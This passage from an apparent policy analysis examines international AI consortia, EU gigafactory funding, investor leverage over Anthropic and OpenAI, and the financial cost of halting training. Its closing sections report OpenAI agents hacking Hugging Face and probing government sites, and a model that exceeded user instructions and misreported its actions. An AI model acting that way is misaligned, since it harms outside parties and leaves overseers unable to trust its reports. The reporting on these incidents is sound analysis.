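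Forethought's list of major decisions covers the choice of developer, the rules a model must follow and when to deploy it, but does not include pausing a training run. An ordinary majority would presumably be enough for that, so the United States could decide alone. The other founders would have access to kill switches at the data centres. If a single leader could use a switch, New Zealand could stop training whatever the vote, but if all nine had to agree, the switches could not restrain the United States.

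### What keeps members in

The strictest design, from Hausenloy and colleagues, would have members stop supplying AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. A European CERN for AI would be gentler. Its planners cite CERN, whose members commit money for at least seven years and may then leave. The planners would suspend or expel a government that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the work. They also want the world to have several centres of AI development, so their plan doesn't depend on stopping members from running their own projects.

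Intelsat's history suggests that rules against rival projects last only as long as members have no good alternative. The 1964 agreements ruled out regional systems. European governments considered threatening to build their own, but they lacked the technology, and the United States was the only founder that could launch satellites. By 1973 the members had capped the American vote at 40 per cent and agreed a procedure for setting up separate networks. Domestic systems competed with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

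Forethought's AI treaty is the only one of these plans that includes safeguards against its largest member, the United States. Half the computers would be outside the country. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a model has to be decrypted to run, and half the computers would be in the United States. Members would also need approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, such a run costs about $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion, more than public estimates for any run so far, so today's developers could train considerably larger models before needing approval.

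### What Europe is paying for

No government has joined anything like these designs. The nearest thing to shared public funding is the EU's gigafactory programme, run by EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC has the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues recommend for a CERN for AI. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) describes three sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each and four with at least 75,000. Together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

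According to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026), about €10 billion of the €30 billion is to come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Even the full sum, about $34 billion, is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre. The roughly €1 billion that Stanciuc found firmly committed is the EU's own share from its current budget, which participating governments must at least match. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its post-2027 budget, which it has not yet adopted. Spain and Portugal have pledged €200 million for the first phase, but had not agreed on a gigafactory by late October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

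The EU may contribute at most 17 per cent of the cost of each site's computing equipment. At that limit, €5 billion would support about €29 billion of equipment, close to the headline figure. The €1 billion already committed would support about €6 billion, enough for little more than one site.

Bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to come forward. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, the Commission had received no bids and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of early bids is weak evidence of low interest. But the Commission has since extended the deadline again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Companies from the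 United States, Britain, Japan and India may take part, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026).

The EU's AI Gigafactories programme pays for computers without governing what anyone trains on them. EU law allowed governments either to invest directly in the equipment or to promise to buy computing time (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The tender uses the second method, with the public buyers as a "strategic anchor customer". The private consortium raises the money and runs the site, while the governments receive a guaranteed share of its time. They can choose what to train with that share but would have little influence over the rest, because a buyer that commits before construction starts can't easily threaten to withdraw. American cloud companies may be anchor customers too, and the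 services they run there may be exempt from the programme's sovereignty conditions.

A European research body could do more to shape training. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designs it well. Critics in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* think the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre they want.

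Campus AI, the French project of MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral, would cost three to four times as much as the gigafactory programme at full size. Abu Dhabi and France are both involved, but the arrangement resembles a commercial venture such as Stargate more than a state consortium. No publicly known term gives either government a say over what Mistral trains there. The campus could still change who trains frontier models, since Mistral, as McNeil notes, has not kept pace with OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

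### Speed, secrecy and American reluctance

Critics doubt that governments could move fast enough. Intelsat's first agreements came two years after the American law that created COMSAT. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a frontier training run rises almost sixfold in that time. Forethought replies that Intelsat was quick for a treaty, because a small group signed an interim deal and left the hardest questions for later. The permanent agreements took another four years to negotiate and bring into force.

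EuroHPC started even faster, ten months after the Commission proposed it. It then had trouble hiring, and Petropoulos and colleagues cite an audit that found only 36 staff. Its gigafactories should begin operating within 18 months of selection in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so some may not open until the second half of 2028.

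Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a slow project because they want its researchers to build safe systems before powerful ones. That works only if the ban on everyone else holds. Otherwise, a cautious consortium would fall behind private developers and have no influence over the most dangerous models.

The risk of leaks is a harder objection to answer. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be "hard, if not impossible" to stop the technology spreading from a multinational project. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose from the public although about 130,000 people worked on it. But Soviet spies still obtained its secrets. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had arrived with the British mission, and critics of a consortium fear this kind of leak.

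Supporters propose to protect the consortium's models by restricting access. Forethought suggests starting with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and giving later members less access. This might protect a model better than private companies do now, though probably not as well as the United States could alone. It would also exclude most of the countries on whose behalf supporters call for international control. Even among allies, American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellites.

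The United States may also see little reason to join. It would pay more than half the cost and put half the computers abroad, even though American companies are already building clusters with private money. Putting computers abroad would also conflict with President Trump's threat in November to tax companies that build data centres in other countries.

Forethought replies that the United States could have built a satellite network alone too. COMSAT raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money) in an oversubscribed share sale and had ordered its first satellite before any ally signed. The US government still chose to work with partners, though they put little pressure on it to do so. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

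Allies have more to bargain with this time. American developers depend on chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands and chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Forethought suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold supplies, although its own plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The threat would be risky for governments that rely on American military protection. Forethought thinks Washington would be more willing to share control if its leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but that they probably will not expect this. It wants a treaty ready in case an event suddenly changes their minds.

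## Do shareholders gain a say over safety decisions?

In a consortium, a treaty would spell out each government's votes. A state fund that buys shares gets whatever rights the developer agreed to sell, and the two sides usually keep most of that agreement private. Managers, supervised by a board, decide whether to delay a model, how much to spend on testing it and which uses to forbid. A shareholder who cares about safety can affect these decisions only by influencing the managers or the directors.

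### How an investor can influence a developer

The table lists the usual routes, and whether a state fund with a small stake in a private developer is likely to have them.

| Route | What it allows | Does a state fund have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Electing directors, approving mergers | Yes, but too few to decide anything |
| Board seat | Hearing plans early and voting on them | Not at Anthropic or OpenAI |
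| Veto | Blocking certain decisions, such as issuing new shares | Unknown, because the contracts are private |
| Information rights | Seeing accounts and forecasts | Probably, until the company lists |
| Conditions in the deal | Paying only if the company does something | Possible, but none about safety is public |
| Refusing the next round | Making the developer find money elsewhere | Yes, while it depends on private investors |
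| Private access to managers | Raising a worry or asking a favour without a public record | Yes |

Vetoes can give a small investor more power than votes do. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that before Anthropic listed, its preferred shareholders (investors with special rights) elected one of its seven directors. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board (five directors on a full board). A separate agreement listed these decisions, but Anthropic has not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned safety.

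Conditions are common in these deals, but the public ones concern business. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. An investor could equally make its money depend on an outside safety test before each release.

Information rights are of limited use for judging safety, because a company's accounts show what it spends on computing but not whether a model deceives its testers. To learn that, an investor would need reports from the safety staff, which a developer has good reason to withhold from a shareholder that also owns part of its rivals.

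### What the votes can decide

An investment of $10 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion buys 0.8 per cent of OpenAI. Even MGX's whole $49 billion fund would buy less than 4 per cent. Neither stake would let an investor elect a director, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the entire board. The foundation has this control through its right of appointment, as it held only 26 per cent of the company after the 2025 restructuring.

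Anthropic separates votes from ownership more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its listing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 per cent of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
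| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The general vote elects the other three directors, and the founders' share has a majority of that vote, so the founders can elect all three without anyone else's support. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

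Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, and that neither can vote on general matters. Anthropic's charitable fund holds about another 5 per cent in non-voting shares. If MGX owns 3 per cent of the company, the top of the range estimated earlier, and all its shares are Class A, it has a little over 2 per cent of the general vote, which is too little to block a founder's choice of director.

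Ordinary shareholders could matter in two situations. The first is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share. It then follows the way the Class A votes split, so the public would in effect decide. The second is when fewer than three founders have remained in the share's holding company for 90 days, at which point the share disappears. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so a hostile investor would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors whom shareholders choose. The trust would still elect a majority of the board.

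Investors once had a way to remove Anthropic's trust. Before the listing, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, studied the company's structure and found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried's view that this threat would make the trust's directors back down if investors strongly opposed them. loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. Since the filing, Mowshowitz has reported that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under either arrangement, a fund with 3 per cent would need the support of many others.

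It is also unclear who at Anthropic would have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly left this decision to the board, though the board has a safety and risk committee of two directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. A listed company is under pressure from its share price to meet such targets every quarter, even if no shareholder has enough votes to threaten the board.

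### Leverage from the next round

An investor with a very small stake in a company can still supply much of a funding round. An investment of $10 billion buys 0.8 per cent of OpenAI, but it would have been half of the $20 billion the company was trying to raise in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, $20 billion would cover about five and a half months of losses, and $10 billion about twelve weeks.

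We can't tell from these figures when the cash would run out, because an operating loss differs from cash spending. The loss includes depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over several years, even if the company paid for it long ago. It leaves out most of what OpenAI spends in the quarter on new equipment or on deposits for future capacity. The adjusted figure usually also leaves out pay in shares, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the unadjusted loss of $13.5 billion. OpenAI's cash spending could be well above or below either figure.

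OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, so an Emirati refusal in November might have lowered the price but would not have forced the company to change a safety policy to stay in business. An investor's refusal matters more when a developer has little cash, large bills and few other buyers. Lenders can have similar leverage when a developer needs its next loan.

Anthropic has moved far from that position. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale, so the soft power that worried Amodei in 2025 now matters little. It could return, because Anthropic has committed to much larger spending in later years.

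Investors have used conditions to change how a developer is governed. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI did so in October. SoftBank wanted shares in a more conventional company and made no publicly known demand about safety. But its condition put $20 billion at stake over how much control OpenAI's non-profit would keep, which affects safety decisions for years afterwards.

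### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023, investors showed how much informal power they could have. OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company at the time and owed no duty to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

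Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor but had no seat on the board, so it could not vote to bring Altman back, though it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Gioino reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to both the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The two are hard to separate, since many employees also owned equity and the revolt was so effective partly because an investor was willing to hire everyone.

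The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. An independent review concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, though Gioino cites reports that safety was also a factor. Investors wanted Altman back, but there is no good evidence that they wanted him to take more risks. The effect on safety was indirect, because directors who were willing to overrule the chief executive lost their seats, which may make their successors less willing to do so.

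Fried thinks the dismissal achieved the opposite of what the directors wanted. He and Reiter compare it with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, but the following year Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission power over investors, the third being Anthropic. Their cases show that the arrangement can fail, but are too few to show how often it does.

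A state fund would find it hard to copy what Microsoft did. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and could employ OpenAI's researchers in its own laboratories. A fund like MGX could have told the board that it would never invest again, which would have hurt OpenAI, but it could not have hired 770 people within a week.

### Who obtained the safety powers in 2025

OpenAI restructured in 2025 partly in response to what investors wanted, but public officials obtained the main safety terms. The company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. To proceed, it agreed to terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California agreement explicitly allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

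Stokel-Walker points out that Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after advice from an internal group. The committee can intervene, but its members have reasons to hesitate. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, is a foundation director who attends the company's board without a vote.

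Fried argues that the new directors are no more constrained than the ones who dismissed Altman in 2023, so a similar clash with investors could happen again. He doesn't expect the current board, which Altman chose, to do anything drastic soon, but later directors might be less friendly to management. He also thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure makes it hard to list at a good price. Investors would then have influence without votes or meetings, just by offering less for the shares. But the attorneys general could refuse, and nobody has publicly reported such a request.

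### Investors and the Pentagon dispute

The clearest public case of investors discussing a safety limit with a developer came in March 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic over its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei talked to major investors, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives, and that some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration.

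Anthropic's investors mainly wanted its quarrel with officials to end. Although the disputed contract was worth only about 1 per cent of the company's revenue, businesses supplied about 80 per cent, and a blacklisting could frighten many of them away. Some investors complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some also thought he could not give in without losing employees and customers who admired his stance.

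Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. The six are a small sample of the roughly 270 smaller investors, and Mathews points out that the largest shareholders' views count for more.

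Amazon, an Anthropic investor, gave the company little help in its dispute with the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Other investors also stayed silent in public. It is unclear whether they were withholding support, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for the silence.

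Anthropic kept both bans. Within three months investors put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times February's valuation. If any large investor had threatened to withhold money unless Anthropic settled, the threat evidently failed or others replaced the money. The dispute suggests that investors can get a developer's managers to listen without getting them to comply, at least when the developer is growing fast and its founders hold the votes.

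### What state funds have asked for

Neither Reuters nor Mathews mentions any state fund, although MGX had co-led Anthropic's February round a few weeks earlier. MGX's owners had a reason to want the dispute settled, since the UAE depends on the same administration for its chips. They may have stayed out of it or spoken to Amodei privately. There is no public case of a state fund pressing a frontier developer for more or less safety.

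Varghese reports that MGX's May statement about supporting research on safety and interpretability (the study of how models produce their answers) also promised more computing capacity for Claude. The computing is likely to cost far more than the research. He also describes an October meeting at which MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. One board meeting isn't enough to establish what a fund cares about, but MGX has not publicly promised to fund a given amount of safety research or to sell its shares if a developer cuts it.

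Some researchers want investors to do more. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists investors among the groups that could act alone on the pace of frontier AI, and notes that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars at stake. However, there is very little research on whether investors have changed what AI developers do about risk. Most of the relevant work consists of theoretical models of competition, and the rest is journalism and legal analysis.

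### One fund, three rivals

Those models do help with a question that MGX's holdings raise. If a fund owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, it may not care much which one wins, and might prefer all three to take fewer risks. Economists call such overlapping holdings common ownership.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model by Armstrong and colleagues that captures the point. Several developers race to build a transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Cutting safety makes a developer more likely to win. If it wins, its safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. A number called enmity, *e*, measures how much a developer minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, a rival's safe victory is as good as its own. If all *n* developers are equally likely to win, each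 can expect:

payoff = expected safety × [1/*n* + (1 − *e*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*]

Suppose three developers each choose a safety level of 0.9. One of them could cut its own level to 0.7, which would raise its chance of winning from a third to a half. If *e* is 1, the cut raises its expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.35. If *e* is 0, the cut lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80. With these invented numbers, cutting safety raises the developer's expected payoff only if *e* is above two-thirds.

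A fund's enmity, *e*, depends on how its stakes in competing developers compare. If it owns 2 per cent of one developer and 1 per cent of each rival, a rival's victory is worth half as much to it as the first developer's, so *e* is 0.5 and it would prefer the safer course. If it owns 3 per cent of one and 0.5 per cent of the others, *e* is above 0.8 and it would favour the cut. Nobody outside MGX knows its exact stakes, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to its own.

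A common owner would not share all of society's reasons for caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for the benefits, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest to come first. Common ownership weakens the contest, but it reduces the danger only to the extent that a disaster would damage the owner's investments, and it does nothing about impatience. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back when each can hide its capabilities. An investor in both might be able to reassure them about each other's progress, but it would have to know a lot about their models and be free to pass confidential information between competitors.

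Competition can also encourage safety when customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, so an owner of the whole industry would want them to spend less. Tsoy's model covers problems that customers notice, such as toxic answers and misuse, while the racing models cover a disaster that no customer can judge beforehand. Common ownership might therefore make developers more careful about catastrophes and less careful about ordinary faults.

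For now, the effect in either direction is probably small, because MGX does not run any of the three companies. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but the value of both what they keep and what they give away depends on Anthropic. They also control its general vote, so their hostility matters more than MGX's. MGX's money helps all three companies compete by paying for computing power. That effect is also small, since other investors could have supplied most of the money, but it does not require MGX to persuade anyone.

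Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they supply computing capacity or chips. A common owner that wanted developers to slow down could do more by delaying chips than by speaking up at a shareholders' meeting. But these suppliers earn money from every cluster the developers build, so they have a strong reason to want all the developers to keep building.

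## Do data-centre debts make it harder to slow down?

A developer owes its landlords and lenders money every month, so they can affect what it does without owning shares in it. Critics of the data-centre build-out worry that a company with large fixed bills cannot afford to stop and examine a model that behaves badly. Whether they are right depends partly on how an infrastructure consortium borrows.

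### From a promise to a loan

Suppose a consortium wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre for $38 billion, chips included. Its members set up a project company and buy $9.5 billion of its shares. The company needs to borrow the other $28.5 billion, but few lenders will trust a company that owns only a building site, so it finds a tenant first. The tenant may be an AI developer, or a cloud firm that resells the capacity to one. It signs a take-or-pay contract, promising to pay $8.5 billion a year for five years whether or not it uses the capacity. That figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of a gigawatt.

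The project company pledges that income, the buildings and the chips to the lenders. Interest and repayments on a five-year loan of $28.5 billion at 7 per cent come to about $7 billion a year. Running costs take another $0.9 billion, which leaves the owners about $0.6 billion. That is a poor annual return on their $9.5 billion, but after five years they own the site free of debt, and the buildings and power supply should outlast several generations of chips.

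If the project fails, the consortium's members usually lose only what they put in, unless one of them has guaranteed the loan. The lenders accept this because the developer renting the data centre cannot cancel its lease. If it could, they would lend far less, and the consortium would have to put in much more of its own money. A developer that wants others to finance its computers therefore gives up the right to stop paying for them.

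### Stargate so far

SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion programme over four years. SoftBank took charge of finance and OpenAI of operations. The name now covers several sites, including one in Abu Dhabi, and different companies build them and own the chips.

Several American sites are well past the planning stage. In August 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranked the Abilene campus first among data-centre projects under construction in Texas. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Frontier for OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports that on 19 November the state approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant to power the site. The previous permit covered less than half the power the campus needs, so Vantage was well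 into construction before the state approved most of its electricity. At a site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit.

Even if Stargate accounted for all $89.5 billion of the projects under construction in Texas, that would be 18 per cent of the planned $500 billion, with about 40 per cent of the four years gone. The Texas figure leaves out New Mexico and may leave out the chips, which make up most of a data centre's cost. But it is the value of the projects, and the partners may have paid much less so far. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of an American trade report, concluded in July that the partners still had to prove they could turn the plan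 into working infrastructure.

OpenAI has meanwhile kept enlarging its plans. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company told investors in February that it planned to spend $600 billion on compute, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July. OpenAI also cut its forecast of the cash it would burn to $278 billion, which is still about twice what investors have put into the company in 2026.

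In August OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Ten gigawatts, including chips, would cost about $85 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures, while OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion. Not all of these plans are binding. Radar Digital, a small outlet, reports in *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) that OpenAI discussed revising its expected capacity after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the November elections.

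### Aligned Data Centers

MGX has also bought existing data centres. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock and their partners agreed to pay about $40 billion, including debt, for Aligned Data Centers, an American landlord. Varghese reports that they have completed the purchase.

Unlike Stargate's $500 billion, this money bought something that largely existed already, so it added no computing capacity. The buyers committed a further $5 billion for expansion, which will add some. On Epoch AI's figures, buildings and electrical plant cost about $14 billion a gigawatt, and a landlord often doesn't have to buy chips because its tenants bring their own. The $5 billion would therefore pay for about a third of a gigawatt, or 1.4 gigawatts if all of it is equity and Aligned borrows three times as much.

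Aligned has many tenants, so it could probably keep paying its lenders if one developer ran into trouble. Stargate's sites depend mainly on OpenAI, so their owners and lenders have more to lose if OpenAI's sales stop growing. That gives them more reason to dislike a long halt.

### A six-month halt

Suppose a developer renting the one-gigawatt data centre is training a new model there. Its testers find that the model deceives them, so the developer stops work on the model for six months. The developer still owes $4.25 billion for those six months. The size of the loss and who bears it depend on what the developer does with the machines during the pause.

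| What the developer does | What it pays | What it gets back | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the machines idle | $4.25 billion | Nothing | Its shareholders lose $4.25 billion |
| Rents them out at 20 per cent below its own price | $4.25 billion | $3.4 billion | Its shareholders lose $0.85 billion |
| Leaves them idle and stops paying after three months | $2.1 billion | Nothing | Its shareholders lose $2.1 billion, and the project company is $1.8 billion short |

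If the developer stops paying, the project company has received $2.1 billion but owes about $3.9 billion in loan payments and running costs. A guarantor, if there is one, covers the gap. Otherwise the owners must add cash or hand the site to the lenders. The lenders then lose money only if they cannot sell the site or find a new tenant at a high enough price. They can also sue the developer for the rent it promised.

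A developer that rented by the month could have returned the machines and saved the $4.25 billion, though it would have paid a higher rate while using them. Late sales of the new model would cost it the same under either contract. The extra cost of slowing down under the long contract is therefore the rent the developer cannot escape, minus whatever it earns by using the machines for something else. That extra cost may be close to zero when computing power is scarce, and would be largest in a slump, when there is little demand for spare capacity.

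The two sides could write a contract that makes halting cheaper. If the lenders postponed repayments for six months, the extra interest on $28.5 billion would be about $1 billion. The developer could pay that and the running costs, about $1.4 billion in total, instead of $4.25 billion. It would still owe the postponed rent at the end of the contract, for chips six months older, so this would help a developer short of cash more than one that wanted to save money. Public accounts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leases mention no such clause.

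### What lenders want

Fixed bills matter most when a developer has little cash, because a delayed model may mean missed payments. Large debts can also make shareholders more willing to take risks. If a company will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds, its shareholders lose everything whether the model flops or causes a disaster, and only they profit if it succeeds. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to be in that position. Investors valued Anthropic very highly at its listing despite its spending commitments, so its shareholders have a lot to lose from an accident. This could change if valuations fell sharply while the bills stayed the same.

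Defenders of debt finance argue that lenders would push a developer towards caution. A lender earns the same interest whether a model is a modest success or a historic one, so it gains nothing from a gamble. But it can lose a great deal if an accident leads to lawsuits, drives customers away or prompts a regulator to shut the developer down. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took its two newest models offline after a government order.

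But a lender mainly wants to be paid on time, and a long halt threatens that too. The lender should favour a halt only if it reduces the risk of default after an accident by more than it raises the risk of default from lost sales. A halt adds very little default risk for a developer with $200 billion in the bank, but it could add a lot for one that needs new investors every few months.

Many lenders also have little reason to look at the models. They lend to a project company, which may lease the data centre to a cloud firm that sells computing to the developer. If Google or Broadcom has guaranteed the payments, the lenders will study that company's accounts. No lender is publicly known to have made a data-centre loan conditional on safety tests.

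In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was OpenAI's most serious accident, but SB Energy still leased it the ten-gigawatt campus in August. SB Energy is not a neutral judge, since SoftBank, which backs SB Energy, also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Financiers may also have expected little from regulators. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes Trump's remark in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

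### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times that summer and autumn, despite its commitments. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

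On 18 August, the day after news of the ten-gigawatt lease, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

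OpenAI halted training again on 25 September, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. Condon reports that it expects to have to "hit pause" in future too. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

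This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' fear, that a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments will never stop anything. It is much weaker evidence about a halt as long as the one in the example. OpenAI's compute spending averages about $1 billion a week, so a two-week pause would have wasted at most about $2 billion even if every machine had stood idle. Most kept working. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the September halt covered internal research and left ChatGPT and the company's services for software developers running.

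OpenAI was also so short of computing power that in early September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position can move chips from a halted model to paying customers and lose little or nothing on its rent. Many of OpenAI's largest sites are also still under construction, and tenants usually start to pay only when a site opens. Whether these debts make it harder to slow down will be clearer when OpenAI owes rent on several finished campuses and demand is weak.

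Shelving the model did not cause a long interruption either. Mowshowitz reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have waited longer, or shelved other models, if it had owed less.

Safety work also uses some of the capacity that a developer has promised to pay for. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. If all the work on a one-gigawatt cluster were monitored, the monitors would take up a sixth of the machines, worth $1.4 billion a year. A developer with spare machines can easily provide this capacity, but one that is turning customers away loses sales by doing so.

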